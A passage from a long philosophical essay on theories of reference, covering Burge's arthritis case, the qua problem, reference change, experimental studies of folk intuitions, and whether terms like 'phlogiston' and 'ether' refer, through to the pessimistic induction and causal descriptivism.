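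Burge then imagines the man with exactly the same physical history and sensations, but in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the pain in his thigh. What he tells his doctor there is true. Since nobody in that community has a word for arthritis as we understand it, Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis there, only beliefs about the wider condition. His beliefs differ between the two cases even though everything inside his skin is the same.

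The argument depends on taking the man's mistake at face value. One could say instead that he has the wider concept in both situations, and that in the first he is only wrong about which concept the English word "arthritis" expresses. Burge replied that we do not ordinarily reinterpret people like this when they partly understand a word. The man also behaves as though he had been wrong about his disease, and not just about English. This is good evidence about how we report beliefs, but it is less certain that it shows how to individuate the states that explain his behaviour, since in both situations he would go to the doctor, point to the same leg and ask for the same pills.

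Burge later applied the point to Twin Earth. Oscar1's belief that water quenches thirst is about water, so Oscar2, who has never had anything to do with water, cannot share it. The same type of vehicle could then have different contents in the two heads, and no one could tell what it was about by examining the vehicle alone.

### Which kind the sample belongs to

A glass of water is a sample of water, but also of liquid, of a drink and of a compound of hydrogen. The first animal that somebody called a tiger was also a cat, a mammal and a predator. Pointing at an object doesn't determine which of these kinds the speaker is naming. A causal link doesn't either, because the cause of the speaker's experience belongs to all of them. This is called the qua problem (from the Latin for "as"), because the speaker must name the sample as a member of one kind and not another.

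Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who had defended a causal theory, concluded that a purely causal one could not solve the problem. Their hybrid theory adds a descriptive element when a term is introduced. The person naming the sample must think of it under a general heading, such as "animal", and must have in mind an underlying nature that explains some of its features. The causal link picks out the sample, and the description narrows down the kinds that the term could name. Putnam's own formula, "this liquid is water", already does something like this with the word "liquid", and he says that such headings may be explicit or implicit.

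The description creates two problems for the hybrid view. First, if the first person to name a cat thought of it as an animal, and cats are really robots, then on a strict version of the view the naming failed and "cat" refers to nothing. Putnam held that "cat" would still refer to the robots. A more cautious general term, such as "thing", would make this failure less likely, but it would rule out fewer kinds. Second, the general term needs a reference of its own. If "animal" gets its reference through another description, the terms in that description need references too, and at some point the theory must reach terms whose reference it can explain without descriptions. This second problem matters more for concepts than for words, because a theory that aims to naturalise content cannot assume that the thinker already has the concept of an animal.

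Even an exact statement of the speaker's intention may not settle what a word refers to. Jylkkä points out that cats share a lineage, a genome and a physical makeup, so there may be no single deep property that determines what "cat" refers to until speakers or experts choose one. Putnam's definition of sameL has a similar gap, because which properties count as "important" depends on people's interests. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, this forces Putnam to replace the single same-substance relation with several that depend on the theory in use. If so, his theory of meaning can no longer guarantee that scientists with different theories refer to the same thing.

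### How "Madagascar" moved

Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that names have sometimes changed their reference without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo seems to have misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island, and others followed him. Each speaker meant to use the name as the previous one had. A simple version of Kripke's theory therefore implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, but it now refers to the island.

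Evans thought that Kripke had put the causal relation in the wrong place. He linked the name to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. For us that source is the island, where almost all our beliefs about Madagascar come from. Devitt's solution is closer to Kripke's. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people ground a name in its bearer at the baptism and again whenever they meet the bearer and use the name. After enough voyages, the groundings in the island outnumber and outweigh the old ones. Putnam's theory of kind terms is less vulnerable to this problem than the simple version of Kripke's theory, because sameL already relates the sample to most of what the community has called "water".

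Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, tested whether ordinary speakers accept such changes. Their two experiments, each with 200 native English speakers, used a story in which travellers from Earth arrive on Twin Earth in the eighteenth century. One traveller, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says there is water in it. In one version, the group spends the next forty years drinking the local liquid, bathing in it and calling it "water". In the other, they fall asleep for forty years. Mary then returns to the pond, or wakes beside it, and repeats her remark.

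| Experiment | Version | Judged the remark true on arrival | Judged it true forty years later | Changed from false to true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Used the word regularly | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| Water | Slept | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Salt | Used the word regularly | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Salt | Slept | 12% | 16% | 9% |

Koch and Wiegmann count this as evidence for the views of Evans and Devitt. The difference between the versions shows that regular use matters to many people, which the simple theory did not predict. However, 60% still thought Mary's remark about water was false after forty years. This fits Evans's view, since he expected a long middle period in which a name has no clear referent because information from the old bearer survives alongside information from the new one.

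The amendment brings back a problem about error, because if repeated contact can change what a term refers to, repeated mistakes can too. Suppose the walker regularly mistakes foxes for dogs over many years. A theorist who lets new groundings count must explain why the walker's concept has not come to include foxes. Evans's idea of a dominant source may help if most of the walker's information still comes from dogs. But Evans admitted that dominance was not simply a matter of quantity, and he did not work out what else it involved.

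### A narrow intension

Some philosophers accept everything Putnam says about the extensions of the Oscars' words but think the Oscars still share a kind of meaning. Both Oscars would call the clear, drinkable liquid in their lakes "water", and both would agree, if a chemist explained the facts, that their word applies only to liquids of the same nature as that one. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson developed this idea into two-dimensional semantics, in which a word's extension depends on possible worlds in two ways.

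Let a be a world that we suppose to be actual, with a position in it marked as the speaker's. (We need the position because Earth and Twin Earth are in the same universe.) Let w be any possible world, and define

F(a, w) = the set of all x in w that are the same liquid as the watery stuff around the speaker in a.

Putnam's intension comes from holding the supposed actual world, a, fixed. For Oscar1 the local stuff is H2O, so his "water" is true only of H2O in every world w. For Oscar2 it is true only of XYZ. The function F and the narrow intension are the same for both. The narrow intension comes from letting a vary, so that "water" picks out H2O in a world where the watery stuff around the speaker is H2O, and XYZ in a world where that stuff is XYZ. On this account a psychological state does determine a meaning, and that meaning determines an extension once we add the facts about where the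 speaker is.

This is an attractive account of why the Oscars behave alike, but it has trouble with speakers who know very little. Putnam had the same information about elms as about beeches, so if the narrow intension came only from that information, "elm" and "beech" would have the same one. David Lewis suggested in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the description may itself mention causes. For example, a speaker may pick out beeches partly as the things that cause, in a certain way, his own tokens of "beech tree". This distinguishes beeches from elms, but it implies that every speaker has at least a tacit theory of how words get their reference. Supporters find evidence of such a theory in how people judge cases like Gödel's. A causal theorist would answer that a child can refer to her grandmother's village by name without any view, even a tacit one, about how names work.

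The two-dimensional account also doesn't answer the original question about content. If the Oscars share a narrow intension because they both have the concepts of being clear, being drinkable and being nearby, we still need to know how those concepts got their contents. Putnam's theory doesn't explain how "liquid" gets its content either, but it relies less on descriptive concepts.

### Whether "causes" has a fixed reference

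In the late 1970s Putnam himself turned against the idea that causal links could attach words to things in a world that exists independently of our theories. His model-theoretic argument starts from a fact of logic. Suppose that an interpretation r assigns an object r(n) to each name n and a set of objects r(P) to each predicate P. Now take any rule π that rearranges the objects, sending each one to exactly one object with none left over. Define a new interpretation by

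r\*(n) = π(r(n)), and r\*(P) = the set of all π(x) such that x is in r(P).

The sentence "n is P" is true under r if and only if r(n) is in r(P). That holds exactly when π(r(n)) is in the set of rearranged members of r(P), which is the condition for "n is P" to be true under r\*. For example, suppose π swaps the cat Tibbles with a particular cherry and leaves everything else alone. Under r\*, the name "Tibbles" refers to the cherry, but "cat" is true of the cherry, so "Tibbles is a cat" is still true. The same reasoning extends to relations and more complicated sentences. Putnam also showed how to choose the reinterpretation so that whole sentences keep their truth values in every possible world. The truth of everything we say therefore does not settle what our words refer to.

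A causal theorist would say that "cat" refers to cats and not to cherries because cats have the right causal connection with our use of the word. Putnam replied that we can reinterpret this sentence like the rest. Under the rearrangement, there is a relation, call it cause\*, that holds between cherries and the word "cat". If "causes" refers to cause\*, the causal theorist's sentence is also true. Putnam thought it was as hard to see how "causes" could refer to one definite relation as how "cat" could refer to cats.

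*Putnam's Paradox* contains the standard answer to this objection. Lewis distinguishes between conforming to a constraint and making a statement of it true. The causal theory requires that cats actually stand in a causal relation to "cat", not merely that the sentence "cats cause uses of 'cat'" be true on some interpretation. The cherry does not stand in the right causal relation to our use of "Tibbles", so r\* fails the test however we reinterpret "causes". Lewis's answer seems correct. If the objection were sound, it would defeat any explanation of reference, because every explanation consists of words that somebody could reinterpret.

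Lewis himself excluded r\* mainly by appealing to natural classes rather than to causes. He held that some classes, such as the class of cats, are objectively more natural than others, such as the class containing one cherry and every cat except Tibbles, and that words refer to the more natural ones, other things being equal. Putnam would not have accepted that the world is divided into classes in this way. He could also ask why causation, rather than some other relation, makes a word refer. That is a fair request for an argument, and a causal theorist can try to meet it by showing that causation gives the right results in particular cases.

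### Experiments on what people say

Philosophers have usually relied on their own judgements to decide which results are right. Machery and colleagues asked whether other people share those judgements. They gave stories written in English to 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong. Two stories followed Kripke's Gödel case, one of them with a Chinese name, and two followed the Jonah case. In one story, John has heard only that Gödel discovered the theorem. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who took the credit.

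Each answer that agreed with Kripke scored one point, for a maximum of two in each pair of stories. On the Gödel stories, the Americans averaged 1.13 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, a statistically significant difference. On the Jonah stories, the averages were 1.23 and 1.32, and the difference was not significant. The Americans therefore gave Kripke's answer to the Gödel stories little more than half the time, although philosophers had treated it as obvious.

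The samples were small, and Machery and colleagues acknowledged that the groups might have understood the question differently. "Talking about" can mean whom John has in mind or whom the name refers to in his language. Genoveva Martí, whose objection Koch and Wiegmann discuss, thinks that such questions elicit people's theories about names, when what matters is how they use names. The experiment is a good reason not to rest a theory on the unanimous judgment of one's colleagues, but it does not show that names refer in different ways in New Jersey and Hong Kong. It also did not test kind terms, which are the subject of Putnam's theory.

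Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja did test kind terms, in two experiments with ordinary speakers. They compared a strict view, on which a hidden nature alone settles what such a term is true of, with a hybrid view, on which the term has a second sense that depends on what the speaker knows. Jylkkä reports that the results supported the strict view, but he still gives the mind a role in fixing reference. He thinks speakers believe that a kind has some essence, which they may be unable to identify, and that this belief makes the word refer to things with that essence. The Oscars would share the belief, so his explanation partly resembles the two-dimensional one.

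Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, got a different result by offering people an additional answer. They recruited 600 participants online and analysed the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a substance or animal from Twin Earth that lacked the inner nature of water, gold or tigers. In half of the stories it looked and behaved just like the familiar kind, and in the other half it did not. In the water stories, participants chose between saying that the substance was water, that it was not, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately not truly water in another. The other stories offered equivalent choices.

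When the liquid resembled water, 54% said that it was water in one sense but not in another, 21% said that it was water, and 25% gave Putnam's answer that it was not. When it did not resemble water, 81% said that it was not water and 15% chose the two-sense answer, so people were not just picking the longest or safest option. In another experiment, 456 people judged whether the Twin Earth thing belonged to the familiar kind. They were more inclined to say that it did when the question arose from a town's regulations than from a university science department's rule about practical tests. A similar effect appeared among 193 graduate students asked about genetically modified salmon, so inattention probably doesn't explain the result.

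Tobia and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that kind terms have two related senses, one for the hidden nature and one for the appearance. They allow that people may instead be expressing a borderline judgement, as they might about whether a fairly tall man is tall. The results are less damaging to Putnam than they look, because his claim was about the predominant sense of "water", and he had said that one might sometimes call XYZ "water" if one were using it as water. But if both senses are literal, causes and hidden natures fix the word's extension in only one of them.

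Koch and Wiegmann, by contrast, found that about 85% of their participants judged "There is water in the pond" false when Mary first said it. They first trained participants to distinguish what is true from what a speaker has good reason to believe, and excluded anyone who could not learn the distinction. They suspect this training is why more of their participants agreed with Putnam than in some earlier studies. They also offered only "true" and "false" as answers, so participants could not say that the sentence was true in one sense and false in another. When asked what Mary's word referred to on arrival, about half of the same participants chose XYZ or both liquids. Many therefore thought her word referred to the liquid in front of her but judged her statement about it false. Perhaps, as Koch and Wiegmann suggest, they took the question about reference to be about what Mary had in mind.

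## Phlogiston and the ether: why theories about non-existent things strain the causal theory

Franklin was wrong about electricity in several ways, but on Putnam's account he still referred to it, because his description singled out the cause of lightning and other effects. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for something they held responsible for burning, and nineteenth-century physicists used "ether" for something they held responsible for the behaviour of light. Burning and the behaviour of light have real causes, so by the same reasoning the two words would refer to those causes. This is a strange result, because most people who have studied the matter think that phlogiston and the ether do not exist. A theory of reference therefore has to explain why the words did not pick out the real causes.

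### What chemists thought left a burning log

The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century. As Sankey explains in *Translation Failure Between Theories* (1991), chemists thought of phlogiston as a "principle", a basic ingredient that gives certain properties to any body containing it. According to the theory, wood burned because it contained phlogiston, which escaped into the air, and a fire in a closed space went out because air could absorb only a limited amount. The theory also held that phlogiston gave metals their metallic properties. When a chemist heated a metal, it supposedly lost its phlogiston and became a dull powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, supposedly a good source of phlogiston, turned it back into metal.

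The calx weighs more than the metal did, although a metal that loses an ingredient should get lighter. A few defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier argued that the metal gets heavier because it absorbs something from the air. When he heated tin in a sealed vessel, the total weight stayed the same until he opened the vessel and air rushed in. He later named the absorbed substance "oxygen". On his theory, burning combines a body with oxygen instead of releasing phlogiston from it.

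### What physicists thought light travelled through

Sound needs air or some other material to travel through. Physicists who believed that light was a wave assumed that it also needed a medium, and since starlight reaches us, the medium had to fill the space between the stars. They called it the luminiferous, or light-bearing, ether. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, stresses how well the theory worked. It explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation, and Augustin Fresnel's version implied that a disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle, which experimenters looked for and found. James Clerk Maxwell, who showed that light is an electromagnetic wave, remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

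If the earth moves through the ether, light should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Let L be the length of the path in one direction, c the speed of light and v the earth's speed through the ether. The two round trips should take

t_along = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²), and t_across = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

The earth orbits the sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is about one part in a hundred million. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument that could detect an effect that small. They split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back at right angles to each other, and recombined them to form a pattern of light and dark fringes. As they turned the instrument, the pattern should have shifted by about 0.4 of a fringe. It shifted by less than a twentieth of that.

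This did not refute the ether, because Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald suggested that objects moving through it contract by just enough to hide the effect. But in 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same results from principles that mentioned no medium, and he called the ether superfluous. Torretti (2007), in *Getting rid of the Ether*, asks why the idea lasted so long and whether better philosophy might have helped physicists drop it sooner. Physicists went on using Maxwell's equations, which they now took to describe an electromagnetic field that needs no material to carry it. According to a review of William Berkson's *Fields of Force* (1975), however, Einstein reinterpreted the concept of a medium, which then came to be called the field. On that description, physicists may have been talking about the same thing all along.

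### The argument that "phlogiston" refers to oxygen

Suppose Stahl introduced "phlogiston" in the way that Putnam imagined for "electricity", by its effects. We can then argue as follows.

1. Stahl introduced "phlogiston" as the name of whatever causes combustion.
2. If somebody introduces a term as the name of whatever causes an effect, the term refers to the thing that actually causes it.
3. Oxygen causes combustion.
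4. So "phlogiston" refers to oxygen.

The argument applies equally to the ether. If physicists introduced "ether" as the name of whatever is responsible for the wave behaviour of light, and the electromagnetic field is responsible for it, then "ether" refers to the electromagnetic field.

The third premise is a simplification, since a fire also needs fuel and heat. Correcting it would not help the causal theory much, because "phlogiston" would still refer, perhaps to something else involved in burning or to several things.

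The conclusion that "phlogiston" refers to oxygen is hard to accept. Lavoisier said that phlogiston did not exist, and Joseph Priestley, who defended the theory for the rest of his life, said that it did. If the word does refer to oxygen, Priestley was right and Lavoisier was wrong, even though it was Lavoisier who understood what oxygen does. We would also have to say that Lavoisier discovered a good deal about phlogiston, including that it comes from the air.

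The problem also arises outside chemistry. Sankey points out that if theoretical terms referred to whatever caused a phenomenon, they could fail to refer only if the phenomenon was bogus or had no cause. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey 1992) includes "demon" among the terms of discarded theories that we now think refer to nothing. But people used to blame demons for seizures, which are caused by events in the brain, so by the same argument "demon" would refer to those events. If the farmer had introduced "witch" as the name of whatever sickened his cows, the word might refer to a germ. An astronomer who explained oddities in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, would have been referring to a feature of space-time.

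This argument resembles the argument that "witch" is true of Alice because courts regularly applied the word to women like her. Its second premise is more plausible, because it concerns how someone introduced a term rather than how people later applied it, but it leads to a similar result in these cases.

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least roughly true and that the unobserved things they describe, such as electrons, exist. They often say that the terms of a mature science typically refer. Cummiskey also objects that if nearly every term refers automatically, this last claim is true but uninteresting. It would mean only that something led scientists to use their words, which would be just as true of the science of demons.

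### Which premise to give up

Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, calls this the standard objection to the causal theory among philosophers of science, and traces it to a 1976 paper by Berent Enç and to several later writers. Most of these writers think the first premise misdescribes how scientists introduce terms. Sankey says that scientists usually mean a theoretical term to name something that causes an effect in a particular way, not just whatever causes it. Phlogiston was supposed to cause burning by leaving the burning body. Oxygen combines with the body instead, so it isn't what the chemists named. Nothing else does what they described either, so the word refers to nothing.

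These critics disagree about how much the description must include. According to Sankey, Robert Nola thinks it is enough to specify the causal mechanism, while Enç thinks scientists must also specify the properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is. Suppose two chemists agree that something escapes from burning wood but disagree about what sort of substance it is. They can more easily be talking about the same thing on Nola's view than on Enç's. Enç's view makes failure of reference easier to explain, but brings back more of the description theory that Putnam and Kripke attacked.

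Cummiskey thinks that restricting which causes count would not keep the description out. Michael Devitt had said that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use, and is empty if none did. Cummiskey objected that something real always prompts the use of a term, and Devitt suggested requiring an "appropriate" aspect of reality. Cummiskey replied that this doesn't help until somebody explains which aspects are appropriate. He thinks the explanation has to mention what the theorists said about the thing, as well as what prompted them to say it.

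Raatikainen thinks the objection attacks a caricature of the causal theory. Kripke's chain connects speakers with one another and need not connect a word causally with its referent, since someone can introduce a name by description alone. For example, "Jack the Ripper" can mean the man who committed all or most of a certain series of murders. If a different man committed each murder, there was no Jack the Ripper. Similarly, a defender of the causal theory can say "phlogiston" meant roughly "the substance emitted in combustion". Burning emits no single substance of the kind the chemists had in mind, so the term was empty from the start.

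This is a fair defence of Kripke. But Putnam did say that scientists customarily introduce terms for physical magnitudes by describing their effects, so the argument does target a view that someone held. Raatikainen's answer also gives up the same premise as Sankey's, since it replaces "whatever causes combustion" with a description that oxygen does not fit. Raatikainen still has to show that this description was the one that mattered. One reason to think it was is that the chemists used phlogiston to explain the properties of metals as well as burning, and a pure metal contains no oxygen. If "phlogiston" was meant to name the one thing responsible for both, it was empty for the same reason that "Jack the Ripper" would be if there had been several murderers.

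### Bohr's electron

If a description helps to fix what a term refers to, we have to decide how closely the referent must fit it. In 1913 Niels Bohr described electrons as particles that travel round a nucleus in definite orbits. According to quantum mechanics, no particle has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so nothing follows the kind of orbit Bohr described. If "electron" referred only to things that fitted his description exactly, it referred to nothing.

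Putnam (1976), in *What Is "Realism"?*, finds this view in Paul Feyerabend. In Putnam's reconstruction, scientists who introduce a term treat certain laws about its referent as almost necessary truths, and Feyerabend in effect treats these laws as a definition. If nothing obeys the laws, the term refers to nothing, and if two theories contain different laws, they define the term differently and cannot share a referent. On this view, Bohr's later theory could not correct his earlier one, because they were not about the same particles. Thomas Kuhn reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning, and wrote as if each theory referred to the entities of its own "world". Putnam replied that no scientific theory posits such worlds, and that we can only use our own theories to decide what Bohr referred to. According to those theories, he referred either to electrons or to nothing.

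So a theory of reference can be too permissive or too strict. If a term needs only a cause in order to refer, then phlogiston exists. But if the term's description must fit its referent exactly, then Bohr's word "electron" referred to nothing, and ours may also refer to nothing if someone improves on our theory.

### Giving scientists the benefit of the doubt

Putnam answered Feyerabend and Kuhn with the Principle of Benefit of the Doubt, which he had already applied to Franklin. Speakers sometimes make a factual mistake when they describe what they mean by a term, and so describe nothing real. Putnam says we should assume that they would accept a reasonable correction to the description. He requires that it be clear, given what we now know, how to correct the description so that it refers, and that there be no ambiguity in practice about how to do it.

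Bohr's electron meets both conditions. There are particles with the charge and mass he described, one of them in each hydrogen atom, and their flow through a wire is an electric current. We need only drop the orbits from his description. Putnam also observes that Bohr kept using the word "electron" in the 1930s without explanation, which he would hardly have done if he thought it had previously referred to nothing. The principle also gives referents to Mendel's "gene", Dalton's "atom" and Newton's "gravitational field". But Putnam says that it would be unreasonable to extend it to phlogiston, and that present theory gives us no referent for "ether".

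He does not argue for the last two verdicts in detail. The table applies his test to the two theories described above and compares them with Bohr's.

| Term | What later science kept | What later science rejected | Putnam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's "electron" | Particles with the right charge and mass, one in each hydrogen atom, whose flow is electric current | Definite orbits | Refers |
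| "Phlogiston" | A common explanation of burning and calxes, in which something passes between the body and the air | An ingredient that makes bodies flammable and metals metallic, and that leaves them when they burn | Does not refer |
| "Ether" | Waves that cross empty space at a finite speed and carry energy | A material medium with its own state of rest | Does not refer |

To make the description of phlogiston fit oxygen, we would have to place the substance in the air instead of the fuel, reverse the direction in which it travels and stop using it to explain metals. It is also unclear whether oxygen is the right substance, since Henry Cavendish, for example, thought the gas we call hydrogen might be phlogiston. The correction would be neither small nor unambiguous, so Putnam's verdict on phlogiston follows from his own conditions.

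The ether is a less clear case than phlogiston. Much of what physicists said about it is true of the electromagnetic field, and one could argue that thinking it was material was about as big a mistake as Bohr's thinking that electrons move in orbits. Some physicists have never accepted that there is no ether. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, has argued that modern quantum theories still contain something like an ether, because they describe fields that fill all of space, and that physicists avoid the word because of its bad reputation.

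People also disagree about the cases where Putnam judged that a term refers. Putnam thought it a fact that relativity gives us a referent for Newton's "gravitational field". But Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, lists "gravitational force" with "phlogiston" and "luminiferous ether" among the terms of successful past theories that seem to refer to nothing real. Perhaps a force and a field should be judged differently, but the principle doesn't settle this, because it requires us to be reasonable and people disagree about what is reasonable.

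Douven (2000), in *Theoretical terms and the principle of the benefit of doubt*, doubts that we should accept the principle at all. He takes it to say that we should interpret earlier scientists as referring to things that current science recognises whenever this is reasonably possible. He notes that Putnam added it to the causal theory so that the theory would apply to theoretical terms generally. He argues that the principle lacks a justification and, as it stands, cannot have one.

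Putnam defended the principle partly on the ground that it blocks an argument that none of the terms in our present theories refer. That is a reason to want the principle to be true, but not to believe it. If past scientists often failed to refer, we should want to know. The assumption that scientists would accept a correction is better support, because it is about the scientists. It also helps to separate the cases, since Bohr kept the word "electron" and corrected his theory, while Priestley would probably have regarded the news that phlogiston enters burning bodies from the air as a defeat. Still, the survival of a word is weak evidence. Lavoisier had a reason to advertise a break with his rivals by dropping the word "phlogiston", and chemists kept the word "atom" after they found that atoms have parts. It is also hard to establish what a dead chemist would have accepted without first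 deciding what he was talking about.

### The pessimistic induction

The argument Putnam wanted to block is now known as the pessimistic induction, or meta-induction. Suppose later scientists come to regard electrons as we regard phlogiston, and the same happens to genes, molecules and everything else that our theories describe but nobody can observe. If this has kept happening to past theories, we should expect it to happen to ours. In Putnam's version, no term that scientists used more than fifty years ago referred, so no term they use now will turn out to refer either, except perhaps terms for observable things.

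Putnam took the threat seriously because he defended realism by pointing to the success of science. If there are no electrons, he argued, it is a miracle that theories about electrons predict so much so accurately. Laudan objected that if success is a sign that a theory's central terms refer, the central terms of successful past theories should have referred. Ether theories were as successful as any in the nineteenth century, and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, explained how heat passes from one body to another. Yet by Putnam's own account, "ether" refers to nothing. Laudan listed twelve successful theories with central terms that, he said, we now believe did not refer. They include the phlogiston theory, two theories of the ether, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and the theory that living things can arise spontaneously.

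He argued that reference does not guarantee success either. A theory can be about real things even if most of its claims about them are false. Many eighteenth-century chemists gave up the atomic theory because it worked so badly, although atoms exist. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years before geologists adopted a modified form of it.

Realists could make the weaker claim that only some of a successful theory's central terms refer. Laudan thinks this would undermine Putnam and Richard Boyd's advice that scientists should look for new theories that preserve the referents of the old ones, since any particular old term may well have had no referent. He also objects to setting the awkward cases aside as "immature" science. He says that realists generally call a science mature only once its new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which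 makes their claim about mature sciences true by definition.

Mizrahi argues in *The pessimistic induction* that the argument is fallacious whether we treat it as a deduction or as a generalisation from examples. He also rejects the more modest reading, which uses the old theories only as counterexamples to the claim that success is a reliable mark of truth. Generalising from Laudan's list is a problem because Laudan chose theories that had failed, and he admitted that a proper test would require a much more extensive search of the historical record. His twelve cases refute the claim that the central terms of successful theories always refer, but they do not show how often such terms fail to refer.

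What belongs on Laudan's list also depends on the theory of reference. Almost every entry must be removed if terms refer to whatever causes the effects that scientists use them to explain, while Bohr's electron must be added if terms refer only to what fits their descriptions exactly. Laudan used Putnam's charitable standard rather than defending one of his own, though he thought Putnam's was unsatisfactory in important ways. He took the ether as his main example because Putnam had said that the term "ether" failed to refer.

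### Whether "ether" referred to the field all along

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg (1982) defended realism against Laudan in *In defense of convergent realism*. They argued that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. They also argued that a suitable account of reference will assign referents to the terms of many successful older theories, including those that Laudan had used as counterexamples.

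Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, quotes their examples. For the first reply, they used Mendel's theory of heredity. They said that nothing in modern biology is much like the gene as Mendel conceived it, so one could reasonably say that his genes did not exist but his theory was still close to the truth. (Putnam had counted Mendel's "gene" among the terms that refer.) For the second reply, they proposed that an old term refers if we now recognise something that plays many of the same causal and explanatory roles. For example, the ether and the electromagnetic field both explain how light travels. They concluded that "ether" had "referred to the electromagnetic field all along".

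Laudan answered that this standard was much too loose. Aristotle said that a stone falls because it is moving towards its natural place, Descartes that whirlpools of fine matter push it down, and Newton that gravitational attraction pulls it. These supposed causes play many of the same roles, so Hardin and Rosenberg would have to say that Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravitational attraction, although their theories left no room for bodies to act on one another at a distance. All three were referring to the cause of falling, but only in a trivial sense. Laudan thought Hardin and Rosenberg had confused explaining the same phenomena with using the same entities to explain them.

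This repeats the argument about phlogiston. If sharing an explanatory role were enough for reference, "phlogiston" would probably refer to oxygen, since both were meant to explain combustion. But there is a stronger case that "ether" refers than that "natural place" does. Maxwell used his equations to describe the ether, and physicists use nearly the same equations to describe the electromagnetic field, whereas nothing in Aristotle's account of falling corresponds to Newton's law of gravitation. Hardin and Rosenberg could therefore require old and new theories to agree about how the thing works as well as about what it explains, so that "ether" would refer but "natural place" would not. This would mean, as Sankey and Enç had argued, that what a theory says about a thing helps to determine whether its terms refer. Hardin and Rosenberg would also still have to decide whether the field is similar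 enough to the ether, since the field is not a medium and has no state of rest against which Michelson and Morley could have measured the earth's motion.

Laudan also had a more general objection to both replies. Realists believe in electrons because theories about electrons succeed. But if Mendel's theory could succeed without anything much like his genes, and ether theories without anything much like the ether they described, then a theory's success is poor evidence that the world is as the theory describes it. Realists could then no longer rely on modern genetics or physics to work out what the old terms referred to, because they trust modern theories for their success too. A realist might answer that success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it, such as Maxwell's equations, and that these parts tend to survive. But this gives up the claim Laudan was attacking, that success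 supports the whole theory, including its account of what unobserved things are like.

Such disputes have led some philosophers to ask why anyone would use a theory of reference to settle them. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich describe a common argument in which a philosopher proposes a theory of reference, uses it to show that some expression does or does not refer, and then draws a conclusion about something other than reference. They think this is not how to make progress in the philosophy of science. The last step needs separate support. Even if "ether" refers to the field, it does not follow that ether theories were nearly true, because people can refer to something even when almost all their beliefs about it are false.

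Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, proposes a version of the pessimistic induction that does not rely on any theory of reference. Realists say that most of the important things posited by our best theories exist and that most of those theories' central claims are approximately true. Pessimists can reply, without using the word "refer", that this was false of successful theories in the past. Bishop claims only that no theory of reference can defeat this argument, not that the argument shows realism to be false. Ladyman, in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011), argues that the phlogiston theory was partly right about which processes go together in nature, and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring. But he thinks realists should not rest their answer to theory change on whether terms refer.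 Someone who decides that "ether" named the electromagnetic field must still admit that physicists were wrong to believe that a material medium filled space, and the pessimist's argument requires only mistakes of that kind.

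## Amended theories of reference for failed scientific terms

Philosophers have amended the causal theory in several ways so that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, while Bohr's "electron" still refers to electrons. Some add a short description to what fixes a term's reference. Others question whether a word must refer to the same thing every time someone uses it, or to one definite thing at all.

### A core causal description

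Frederick Kroon and Stathis Psillos argued that scientists need a theoretical description, as well as a causal link, to refer to something unobserved. This view is a form of causal descriptivism. In Psillos's version of 2012, φ stands for the phenomena that scientists want to explain and D for a description of how something brings them about. Then

term t refers to x if and only if x causes φ and x satisfies D.

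D should contain only the core of what scientists believe about the thing. Psillos tests each belief by asking whether the thing could still play its causal role if the belief were false. Phlogiston could not have played its role in burning without leaving the burning body, so that belief is in the core. Oxygen meets the causal condition but does not leave the burning body, and nothing else meets both conditions, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

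Physicists needed the ether to carry light waves at a finite speed and to hold their energy on the way. The electromagnetic field does both. Psillos thinks beliefs about what the ether was made of were not in the core, and he concludes that "ether" referred to the field. Hardin and Rosenberg had reached the same conclusion, but their rule could also make Aristotle's "natural place" refer to gravitational attraction. Psillos can avoid that result, because a stone's natural place was not supposed to act on it the way gravity does.

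Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that Psillos can choose the core so neatly only because he knows which beliefs survived. Maxwell thought the ether's material nature was essential. At the end of his treatise on electricity and magnetism, he argued that energy travelling between two bodies must meanwhile be in some substance, because only material things can contain energy. Other scientists made similar mistakes. August Weismann insisted that hereditary material must be divided differently among the body's cells, since otherwise the cells could not differ. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive how heat could have its effects unless it was a fluid. If these scientists misjudged which of their beliefs were in the core, we may be misjudging ours, and then we don't know which of our beliefs about electrons to trust.

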